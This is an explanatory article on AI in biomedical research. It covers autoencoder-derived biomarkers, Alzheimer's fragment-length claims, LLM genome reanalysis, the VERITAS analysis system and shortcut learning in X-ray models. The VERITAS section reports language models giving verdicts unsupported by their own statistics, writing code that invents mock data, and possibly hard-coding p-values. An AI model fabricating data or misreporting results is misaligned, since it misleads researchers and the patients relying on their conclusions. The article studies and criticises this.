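Testing 4,285 features against 141 outcomes requires 604,185 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 30,000 positive results even if no feature were related to any outcome. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. With that threshold, the chance of even one false positive in the whole search is at most 5%.

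Holland and colleagues kept the associations that passed if the feature raised the odds. These 4,463 associations, 0.74% of all pairs, involved 397 features, which the team calls concepts. Images produced more associations than their small number of features would suggest, with 2,251 against 858 for reports and 1,354 for laboratory results.

The correction works only if the individual p-values are right. They are somewhat too small, because the team treated every scan as an independent observation even though the 15,331 training scans came from 11,009 people. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. If repeat scans added no information, a result that just passed the threshold would lie about 4.5 standard errors from zero instead of 5.4, and chance would produce a result that extreme three or four times in 604,185 tests. Patients with many scans would make the problem worse,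 but hardly enough to explain 4,463 associations.

The 4,463 associations also represent fewer separate findings, because each concept accounts for about 11 associations on average and many of the outcomes are stages of the same illness. For example, a laboratory concept for azotemia, a build-up of waste products in the blood, predicts chronic kidney failure, stage IV kidney disease, dialysis and kidney transplantation, all of which can occur as the same kidney disease progresses.

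### Replication in new patients

The team then froze the autoencoders and tested the surviving associations in three groups of patients whose data had not been used in the search. Because they now had far fewer tests to run, they switched to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the results it accepts.

| Group | Patients | Associations retested | Replicated |
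|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic, four hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

Only the second and third groups count as external validation. The community hospital's rate was probably higher because it had more patients, since a real association can go undetected in a small group. At Mayo, fewer than a third of the scans had laboratory results, so the team tested no laboratory concepts there.

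Report concepts transferred badly to Mayo, where only about a third of their associations replicated. The concept for metastatic cancer was the extreme case. Of its 32 associations at the first hospital, 25 replicated in the other Stanford patients, 26 at the community hospital and none at Mayo. Holland and colleagues think this is probably because Mayo codes diagnoses differently. Metastatic cancer surely leads to wasting and blood disorders in Mayo's patients as it does in Stanford's, so a failure to replicate can result from differences in record-keeping as well as from a false association.

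The same reasoning applies to successes. Replication rules out the peculiarities of one hospital, but not biases that all the hospitals share. Every patient in the four groups was ill enough, or worried a doctor enough, to have an abdominal CT scan, and every outcome is a code that an American hospital entered. Sicker patients have more appointments and tests, and so more chances to be given a new code. If that creates an association between some finding and a later diagnosis at Stanford, it will probably create the same one at Mayo.

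### Removing confounders

Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, shows what the shared biases can do. It may appear to predict liver cancer because cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, causes both. Holland and colleagues looked for such confounders with a method called double machine learning, which assumes that

log-odds of the outcome = θT + r(W)

where T is the concept's activity, W is the set of possible confounders, r(W) is the part of the log-odds that the confounders account for, and θ is the effect of interest. One set of models estimates r(W). Another predicts T from W, and the method estimates θ from the part of T that W could not predict. Each model makes its predictions for patients who were not among those used to fit it, which limits overfitting.

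The adjustment variables, W, were age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other concepts strongly associated with the same outcome. After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained at the first hospital, and 643 of 3,109 (20.7%) at Mayo. Most of the losses were ones a doctor would expect. Only 14 of the ascites concept's 68 associations remained, compared with six of the cirrhosis concept's nine associations with liver outcomes.

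Choosing the ten concepts was difficult because some candidates are near-copies of the concept under test and others are consequences of it, and adjusting for either would remove a real effect. The team excluded any candidate whose correlation with the tested concept was 0.35 or more. They picked this cut-off by inspecting results, and they acknowledge that the results changed with it. For an enlarged spleen, the rule excluded the most obvious confounder, liver disease, which can cause the spleen to enlarge and is therefore closely correlated with it. The association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer survived adjustment in all four groups of patients, but it weakened when the researchers put cirrhosis and other liver findings back in by hand.

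The results were easier to believe when a radiologist chose the confounders. The team combined five image concepts for hardened or calcified arteries and adjusted for factors including diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and statin use. The odds ratio for later dementia fell from 2.28 to 1.41 but stayed clearly above 1. For seven report concepts describing the same condition, it fell from 1.61 to 0.93, so the scans seem to contain some information about dementia risk that radiologists don't write down.

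### Giving a feature a name

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features without names. Holland's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, to name them. For each feature, the model compared material from 20 patients in whom it was highly active with material from 20 in whom it was inactive, and wrote one sentence describing the difference. To check the name, the researchers mixed 40 new patients together and had the model sort them into the two groups using only that sentence. They called a feature interpretable if the model sorted at least 75% of the patients correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

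By this standard, 88.6% of the report concepts and 52.5% of the image concepts were interpretable. A name can meet the standard and still misplace ten of 40 patients, and some names cover several conditions at once. For example, one laboratory concept appears in the paper's main text as "cytopenia", a shortage of blood cells, and in a sample output as "cytopenia or high RDW", where RDW measures how much red cells vary in size. A large dictionary also makes it easier to find a concept that fits. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* notes that a model with more features has more chances of matching a known biological category, so it groups features into equal numbers before comparing models.

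The language model named the image concepts from the written reports, so it could not name anything that radiologists leave out of them. Inspecting the scans sometimes revealed what an unnamed concept showed. For example, image concept I76 predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but had no usable name. Radiologists inspected the scans and found severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. This fits earlier evidence that a blocked bowel lets bacteria escape into the body, so I76 is more of a rediscovery than a new sign.

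The best candidate for a new sign is I87, an image concept that predicted 96 of the 141 outcomes, more than any other. Of those associations, 93 replicated at the community hospital and 73 at Mayo. After adjustment for confounders, 52 remained. To locate the pattern, the team masked small cubes in 15 scans and measured how much the concept's activity fell. The drop was concentrated around the liver, spleen, duodenum and the veins that drain the spleen and gut. I87 tends to be active in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but this didn't account for its predictions. The paper calls it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern".

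So far, another hospital can measure I87 only by running Merlin and the published autoencoder. The slurred ECG stroke could be measured without the model once the researchers had defined it as a difference in voltage. I87 has no such definition, so it remains an unexplained output, even though it was found with a method from interpretability research.

### Comparison with published markers

To test whether the concepts added to existing knowledge, the team used an AI agent to screen 342,647 papers on 21 of the outcomes. They reconstructed 411 published markers, such as low albumin or FIB-4 (a liver score based on age and blood tests), in their own data. With the published markers alone, prediction models had an average AUC of 0.749 in new patients. Adding ten concepts for each outcome raised the average to 0.774.

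The gain varied by disease. The AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis and from 0.824 to 0.854 for one form of heart failure, but went from 0.871 to 0.870 for dementia. The image concepts for hardened arteries can therefore be associated with dementia after adjustment without improving its prediction, because the published markers already contain the same information.

Holland and colleagues also compared the ten best concepts for each outcome with the ten best published markers. In new patients, 64.8% of the concepts' associations replicated, against 41.2% for the published markers. The comparison favored the concepts, however, because the team had built them from Stanford scans and tested them in Stanford and the nearby community hospital, while the published markers came from other populations and sometimes had to be approximated. Associations for ordinary diagnosis codes replicated 54.8%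 of the time, and the difference between the codes and the concepts could have been due to chance (p = 0.062).

This comparison is better evidence that the signs are useful than that they are new. The screening kept only papers that were published in a leading journal or had at least 50 citations, so a sign described only in a minor journal last year would have counted as new.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

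Glyph searched for any marker of 141 conditions, whereas Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting AI models, used a sparse autoencoder to study how one model detected Alzheimer's disease from blood. The model, Pleiades, has seven billion parameters and belongs to another company, Prima Mente. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for either one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps control which genes are active.

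Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to embed fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, then trained a classifier on the embeddings. About half of the people had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier research had linked to the disease.

Its researchers first trained small models to predict particular properties from the embeddings, and found that both methylation and fragment length were easy to recover. This showed that the embeddings contained this information, but not whether the classifier used it. They then trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and calculated how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and the activity of all nine closely followed fragment length.

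Fragment length could plausibly matter for biological reasons. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, and when the cell dies, enzymes tend to cut between them. The DNA wrapped around one spool is 147 base pairs long, and a typical fragment, which also includes connecting DNA, is 167. Shorter fragments could result from abnormal packaging or a different kind of cell death.

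To test the idea without Pleiades, the team built a classifier from length measurements alone:

1. They chose 354 regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types, and calculated seven measures of fragment length in each, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate features.
2. They converted each person's values to ranks, to reduce differences between laboratory batches.
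3. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the features that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. Eleven remained.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to the eleven.

They then tested the regression on OPTIMA, an independent cohort of 25 people, where it had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). The same procedure gave an AUC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) when applied to methylation and 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78) when applied to estimates of which cells the DNA came from. A model that combined all three had an AUC of 0.84.

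Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the markers in earlier reports, but the AUC intervals overlap too widely for a cohort of 25 people to support this. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08. Fragment length probably carried some information in this cohort, since the interval for length alone narrowly excludes 0.5.

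It is also unclear whether the information concerns the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the data. This could happen if patients' blood had been processed differently from the controls'. The combined classifier did no better than chance on a set of Parkinson's patients (AUC 0.51). The company takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically. That may be true, but a classifier that had learned the quirks of Oxford's samples would also fail on samples from elsewhere.

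### Who has checked the Alzheimer's result

Goodfire and Prima Mente both gain from a positive result. In a customer story, Goodfire describes how its scientists worked inside Prima Mente's team. A funding announcement carried in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and called the work the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That is a strong claim to base on 25 people. Goodfire's own write-up is more measured and calls the study an early proof of concept.

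Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of the finding. A panel of Alzheimer's and AI experts awarded Prima Mente a $1 million prize in March 2026, but the panel was judging Parthenon, a platform for simulating experiments on virtual cells, according to the AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026).

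Results from other blood tests offer a comparison, although they too come from companies with products to sell. Renew Biotechnologies (2026) reports AUCs above 0.85 for distinguishing several brain diseases by methylation, in a peer-reviewed study of 137 samples. It used a different sequencing method, so Goodfire's weak result for methylation may reflect Goodfire's measurements more than methylation's value as a marker. Circular Genomics (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of another marker, circular RNA, in cohorts of 1,221, 551 and 676 people. Circular RNA reached an AUC of 0.945 for detecting Alzheimer's, compared with 0.877 for pTau217, a protein that existing blood tests measure. To be useful in a clinic, fragment length would need to reach an AUC well above 0.78 or add diagnostic information to pTau217.

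### From association to cause

Some critics think larger cohorts would not fix the underlying problem. *Bridging AI and biology* (*Med*, 2026) argues that foundation models have been slow to help patients because they learn correlations from observational data and so miss the causal pathways that determine how a disease develops and responds to treatment. It proposes hybrid models that combine deep learning with representations of biological mechanisms.

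One result in Glyph supports the critics. High LDL cholesterol is a well-known, established cause of heart disease, yet none of the cholesterol concepts emerged as a major marker of it. Glyph suggests that many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol and which doctors prescribe to people at high risk. The search also ranked ascites, which is mostly a consequence of other illness, among the broadest predictors, so a doctor who went by the list would treat the wrong things.

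A model that represented the effect of statins might have avoided this. But researchers can only build in mechanisms they already know, and these searches are for markers whose mechanisms nobody knows. Knowledge of mechanisms seems more useful at the next step, when researchers decide what to adjust for. Holland and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that future work choose confounders using knowledge of disease as well as statistics.

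They answer the larger objection by saying that Glyph produces hypotheses. They say that an association that survives adjustment does not establish a cause, and that some of their outcomes may be illnesses patients already had but no one had coded. Goodfire likewise describes its method as "hypothesis triage", a way to decide which experiments to run first. This is a fair defence, and an easy source of good hypotheses would be worth having. But the method's value depends on how many of its suggestions turn out to be right, and no one has yet followed up enough of them to know.

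Some of that work would be fairly easy. Researchers could measure fragment lengths without Pleiades, in several hundred people whose blood one laboratory had collected and processed in the same way. I87 would be harder, because radiologists would first have to work out what they are looking at.

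## Language models that analyse patient records and datasets

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a huge amount of text and code, and many current systems can also search the web and run the programs they write. Such a system can propose a diagnosis from a patient's records and cite papers to support it. It can also write and run code to analyse a dataset, then argue for a conclusion.

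How a language model produces each sentence is as hard to follow as the calculation inside a retinal network, and the reasons the model gives may not be its real ones. But while a retinal network returns only a number, a language model can return something a person can check without knowing how the model arrived at it. For example, a geneticist can look up a gene the model names, and a statistician can read a script it writes. How much this helps depends on whether checking takes less work than doing the analysis from scratch.

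### Reanalysing 376 unsolved genomes

About half of people with rare diseases still have no diagnosis after extensive testing, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Sometimes the answer is already in their data. A laboratory may have sequenced a child's genome years before anyone linked the responsible gene to a disease. Specialists rarely have time to re-examine the data.

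Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tried using o3 Deep Research for this work. It is an OpenAI model that searches the literature and writes a report with sources. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) presents the results.

The model received a filtered table of genetic variants rather than raw DNA. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's centre for rare diseases, describes the preparation in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded discussion with three of the study's authors. Sequencing produces a table of perhaps 500,000 variants, with 20 to 30 columns of information about each. Analysts remove the variants that are common in the population, which leaves up to 10,000. Along with this shorter table, the model received standard codes for the patient's symptoms, details such as age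 and, in some cases, a clinician's notes. Most tables also included the parents' data. Its task was to identify the most plausible genetic cause and give the evidence for it.

At least two members of the team then reviewed each candidate using the criteria that clinical laboratories apply to genetic variants. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if the variant met the standard for "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic", a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the result to the family.

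| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (4.9 to 17.6) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% (1.8 to 16.0) |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% (0.1 to 3.6) |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% (1.7 to 40.5) |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% (2.9 to 7.5) |

OpenAI says that seven of the 18 were rediscoveries, meaning the diagnosis had already been made elsewhere but was missing from the research team's records. The paper's abstract lists rediscoveries as a secondary result, so the seven may not be among the 18. If they are, 11 diagnoses were new to everyone. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful, so an ordinary search using up-to-date databases might have found it. The study had no comparison group to show how many of the 18 such a search would have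 caught.

Other findings would have been harder to make with a simple lookup. In one child with early psychosis, the model connected a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The deletion was not in the table, but whole-genome sequencing confirmed it.

The researchers did not measure how much work the false candidates caused. Beggs says the model usually listed between two and six possibilities per case, and sometimes none was right. If that held for all 376 cases, it listed roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, of which about one in 40 to one in 125 led to a diagnosis. Some of the others may yet prove correct, so the number of wrong candidates may be slightly lower than the number that led to no diagnosis.

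The team had first tried the model on patients whose diagnosis was known. It named the right gene and variant twice in a row in 48 of 51 mixed cases, and gave the correct diagnosis twice in a row in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the team used the solved cases to improve the prompt. Obermeyer's group avoided this problem by holding back part of its data until the ECG model was final.

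The reviewers of the unsolved cases could also see the model's confidence scores, which may have made them more willing to accept some candidates. The laboratory test is only a partial check, because it confirms that the patient carries the variant but not that the variant causes the disease. The reviewers judge that using the classification criteria.

### Analysis code for pregnancy data

A script is easier to test if someone has already prepared the data and the answers. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* describes a study in the February 2026 issue of *Cell Reports Medicine* that used the DREAM Challenges, competitions in which teams of scientists analyse the same datasets. The tasks were to predict preterm birth or gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from three kinds of data: gene activity in blood, chemical tags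 on placental DNA, and bacteria in vaginal fluid.

A graduate student and a high school student gave each of eight language models one prompt describing the data and the task. Four produced code that ran: DeepSeek R1, a Gemini model, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 4o. The best, o3-mini-high, was about as accurate as the original human teams and beat them at estimating gestational age from the placental data. All eight models are now old, so the four failures are weak evidence about current models.

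The main check was the competition's scoring, which tests a program on samples whose labels it has not received. As with the Alzheimer's blood test, a program could still score well by detecting differences in how laboratories handled the samples. The datasets were also public, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of winning methods.

The students had results in about three months and submitted a paper within six, while the original teams took years. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the competition had already gathered the data, defined the outcomes and set a human standard for comparison. Marina Sirota, a co-author at the University of California, San Francisco, says the data started out "in good shape".

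Live Science reports on a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that gave language models 293 coding tasks from 39 published biomedical studies. The models got fewer than 40% right when they planned the work themselves. Accuracy rose to 74% when they wrote a step-by-step plan and a researcher reviewed it before any coding began. Reviewing the plan seems a good use of an expert's time because it is much shorter than a finished analysis, but about a quarter of the tasks still went wrong.

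### VERITAS, a system that records its steps

Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, describe a system designed so that a person can inspect every stage of an analysis. The user enters a hypothesis about a collection of medical scans, for example that glioblastomas, which are aggressive brain tumours, have larger contrast-enhancing regions than lower-grade tumours. Several language models, prompted to act as principal investigator, imaging specialist and statistician, then take it through four stages:

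1. **Planning.** The models agree on which patients to compare, what to measure and which statistical test to use. Software checks the plan against the available data, and the run stops if the data cannot answer the question.
2. **Measurement.** A separate image model outlines the tumour on each scan. The system saves the outlines, so a radiologist can look for mistakes.
3. **Statistics.** The statistician model writes code that measures the outlined regions and runs the test. If the code fails, the model can revise it, up to eight attempts in a round. The code must report the effect size, its confidence interval, the p-value and the number of patients.
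4. **Interpretation.** The models discuss the results and return a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive.

A fixed rule then assigns a label to the evidence, using only the numbers from the third stage. The models never receive this label.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p < 0.05, with the effect in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p < 0.05 in the opposite direction, or p ≥ 0.05 with power of at least 80% |
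| Underpowered | p ≥ 0.05 with power below 80% |
| Invalid | The data cannot answer the question, or the code failed |

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. VERITAS calculates power for the smallest effect that would matter. One test compared 13 patients whose tumours had a particular chromosome change with 86 whose tumours did not, and had a power of 38%. A study of this kind would miss an effect of the smallest size that matters 62% of the time, so a negative result is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

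Comparing the label with the verdict shows whether the models' conclusion follows from their own statistics, but not whether those statistics are right. The rule applies to whatever numbers the code reports, so a badly drawn tumour outline or a badly chosen test can still produce "supported".

### Right answers without valid statistics

Stoffl and colleagues tested VERITAS on 64 hypotheses about two public collections of MRI scans, one of 150 people's hearts and one of 501 patients with brain tumours. Five of the hypotheses were deliberately unanswerable. The team ran each hypothesis ten times and took the most common result. The scores below are for the other 59, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the main model.

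| Method | Correct verdict | Correct evidence label |
|---|---|---|
| One model, given summary figures, no code | 55.9% | – |
| One model, one script, measurements supplied | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| One model, one script, raw data | 76.3% | 61.0% |
| One model, several attempts, raw data | 74.6% | 64.4% |
| VERITAS | 81.4% | 76.3% |

Of the 59 hypotheses, 37 were true, so a program that always answered yes would have been right 63% of the time. VERITAS got 48 verdicts right, only three more than the best single model. It had a clearer advantage in producing the right evidence when compared with other methods that worked from raw data.

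Testing the five hardest hypotheses required statistical models with several variables, and all five hypotheses were true. The single language models reached the right verdict in up to 92% of runs, but none produced a correct evidence label. They had apparently guessed, or relied on what they had learned about brain tumours in training. VERITAS produced the right evidence in 16% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in 30% with a set of smaller models. A researcher who saw only the verdicts would have had no reason to doubt the single models.

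Stoffl and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 wrote a single script from raw data, 45% of its yes verdicts lacked support in its own statistics. In about 11% of cases, it answered yes although the p-value was missing or not significant. VERITAS reduced these rates to 20% and 0.4%. Single models that could revise their work did better than VERITAS on the first measure, at 13% to 15%. They warn that the rates for different methods have different denominators, so small gaps between them mean little.

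Code that generates mock or random data in place of real measurements is more worrying. VERITAS produced such code in 3.6% of cases on GPT-5.2 and 10.9% with the smaller models, more often than any single model did. The paper attributes some of the difference to VERITAS attempting harder analyses where the others took shortcuts.

Another measure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. VERITAS on GPT-5.2 "hard-coded" a value in its significance test in 15% of cases. In one passage, this value is the threshold, which would be harmless because most statisticians write 0.05 into their code. In another, it is the p-value itself, which would mean the model had invented the result.

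In 86.6% of runs with GPT-5.2, VERITAS reported the type of test, sample sizes, effect size and p-value, the four things someone would need to verify the analysis. However, a script that makes up its data can also report all four, so a complete record lets someone check for errors but doesn't rule them out.

Other systems have done worse. Stoffl and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of several AI research systems in which none completed a study from start to finish and the models often made up results. People make mistakes too, but the VERITAS tests did not include human analysts for comparison. Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science about a client who complained that an AI missed 15% of cases on a task but did not know that his own employees missed 25%.

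### What it costs to check a gene, a script and a narrative

No study seems to have compared how much work it takes to check each kind of output, but the evidence suggests that gene candidates take the least relative to the work they replace. Catherine Brownstein, who worked on the rare-disease study, says in OpenAI's discussion that she can spend several hours on a single variant before realising that it can't be the cause. If each of the model's candidates took one reviewer an hour, a case would take two to six hours. Across all cases, that would come to about 40 to 125 hours of review per diagnosis. Starting again with up to 10,000 variants in each of 376 genomes would take far longer.

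Ranking the cases can also save time. *aiDIVA*, a study of AI tools for rare-disease diagnosis, reran 4,877 unsolved cases through an updated analysis. A clinical expert then inspected only the 500 with the highest scores and solved 45 of them.

Much of the remaining work is reading. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2025) notes that clinicians using established software must still match the genes it lists with evidence scattered through clinical prose. *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the relevant papers and extracts the details. It reports that the tool found 97% of relevant papers and cut analysts' review time by 34%, so a three-hour review would take about two. However, the tool was only about 80% accurate at extracting details such as a patient's symptoms or the pattern of inheritance, so an analyst still has to check the paper before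 relying on a detail that could decide the diagnosis.

These savings depend on geneticists having shared databases and agreed criteria for judging a variant, and they shrink when the model proposes something new. In a patient with vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their pigment, o3 Deep Research suggested a deletion in a gene called S1PR1. Brownstein's first reaction was "What? No." She then found that the model had located a paper from about 2000 that proposed a role for the gene, and several others that gave more detail on the biology. She could check the papers quickly, but finding out whether the deletion causes vitiligo will take laboratory experiments, which the model has not made easier.

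The effort needed to check a script depends on what could be wrong with it. A crash is obvious, and on the pregnancy data a bad prediction showed up as a low score. Rerunning a script is quick, but it won't reveal that the script makes up its data. Someone has to read the code to catch that, and they must also know the medicine to catch a badly chosen comparison. Checking a long analysis this way should still take less time than writing one from scratch. For a short analysis of unfamiliar data, an expert might prefer to write her own.

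Conclusions written as narrative take the most work to check. *Brain AI Scientist* (Zhao, Gu and Fang, 2026) presents a system that combines a psychiatric patient's brain scan and records with published research, and writes a report that includes treatment options. For a ten-year-old boy with autism, the system generated 37 hypotheses about which brain regions were involved and kept the 26 for which it found support in the literature. From these it derived 65 possible biomarkers, citing 90 papers.

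The system did its own checking, and the check is weaker than it looks because a search will turn up some support for a great many hypotheses. By the paper's count, more than 25,000 studies have reported altered connections between brain regions in psychiatric and neurological disorders. Evidence that a region behaves differently in a group of autistic people also doesn't establish that it does so in this boy. The report ranked neurofeedback, in which patients try to change their brain activity while watching a live display of it, among the preferred options that could start now. In a table linking treatments to biomarkers, the entry for patient-specific evidence reads "Not specified; requires clinician review".

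A clinician who followed that instruction would have to read 90 papers for one patient, which would take more than two working weeks at an hour each. She would then know only whether the report had represented the papers fairly. A trial would be needed to show whether the treatment would help the boy. Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 17 autism cases, and it scored higher than GPT-3.5, a much older model, on automated measures of report quality. Those scores do not show whether any recommendation was correct.

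Even with genes, reviewers can quickly check only the candidates the model lists. They can reject a wrong gene in a few hours, but checking the list won't identify a gene the model missed. Of the 376 cases, 358 still have no diagnosis, and the only way to find out whether the model missed something in them is to search those genomes again.

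## Accurate models that rely on the wrong signal

When a model returns only a probability of disease, with no gene or script to check, researchers usually judge it by its accuracy on new patients. But a model can be accurate on new patients without detecting the disease if something else in the data predicts the label.

### How recognising a hospital can pass for diagnosis

Suppose researchers pool chest X-rays from 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. Hospital A has 300 patients with pneumonia and hospital B has 10. A network learns only to recognise which hospital took each X-ray, so it gives every patient at A a high pneumonia score and every patient at B a low one.

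To calculate the AUC, we compare each of the 310 ill patients with each of the 1,690 others, which makes 523,900 pairs.

| Ill patient from | Other patient from | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 297,000 | Correct |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tied |
| B | B | 9,900 | Tied |
| B | A | 7,000 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (297,000 + 109,950) / 523,900, or about 0.78. Within either hospital every pair is tied and the AUC is 0.5. For any two hospitals, the AUC of this model is

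AUC = ½ + ½(p − q)

where p is the share of ill patients who come from A and q is the share of the others who do. Here p is 0.97 and q is 0.41.

Testing the network on new patients from the same two hospitals would give 0.78 again, because the shortcut it has learned works as long as the patients come from A and B. This test is the usual guard against overfitting, but it doesn't help here because the network hasn't memorised its examples.

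### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found nearly this situation in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of Mount Sinai's images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. On the pooled test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The team added that comparison only after outside review of their analysis.

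A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's and 0.815 on Indiana's. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set, but only 23% in Indiana.

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the team ran an experiment to isolate the effect of unequal disease rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below gives the result of the formula above for each set.

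| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Test AUC, both hospitals | AUC from the hospital alone | Test AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes each figure there uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so the decline there is less certain than the improvement on the pooled test.

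A separate network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from misclassified only 14 of 30,450 test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because the rest of the image also contained clues. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that it was detecting subtle differences in scanning, processing and file compression.

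MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Haoran Zhang, who co-wrote a later study of bias in imaging models, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough of it. Training on one hospital's data removes differences between hospitals, but a model can still rely on differences within the hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished, without error, portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The researchers learned the reason only afterwards, which was that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

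Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Knowing the department would still barely help a model predict pneumonia. The formula gives an AUC of about 0.51 for ranking patients by department, partly because the emergency department supplied only 7% of the images. This shortcut would be a bigger problem at a hospital that used one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients.

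### COVID-19 and the worst possible training data

Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another. In the formula, p is then 1 and q is 0, so a network that recognises the source has a perfect AUC. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) audited models trained this way. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the developers had shared instructions for building their models but not the trained models. The auditors therefore built hundreds of models from similar instructions, so their results describe the common method rather than any one product.

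DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the usual way, combining 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. To make the second fairer, they took both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from the same dataset, with AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992. On the other dataset, their AUCs dropped to 0.70 and 0.76, a loss of about half or more of their apparent advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5).

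The drop remained when the team checked for other causes. The published images might have shown more severe disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also tried simpler models.

They then altered images to find out what the models were using. When they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative patient's X-rays, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. To check that the model wasn't just reacting to any alteration, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the output more. Moving another negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also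 raised the output more than nearly all random patches did. The probability was still below 1%, so shoulder position alone would not have caused a false alarm in that patient.

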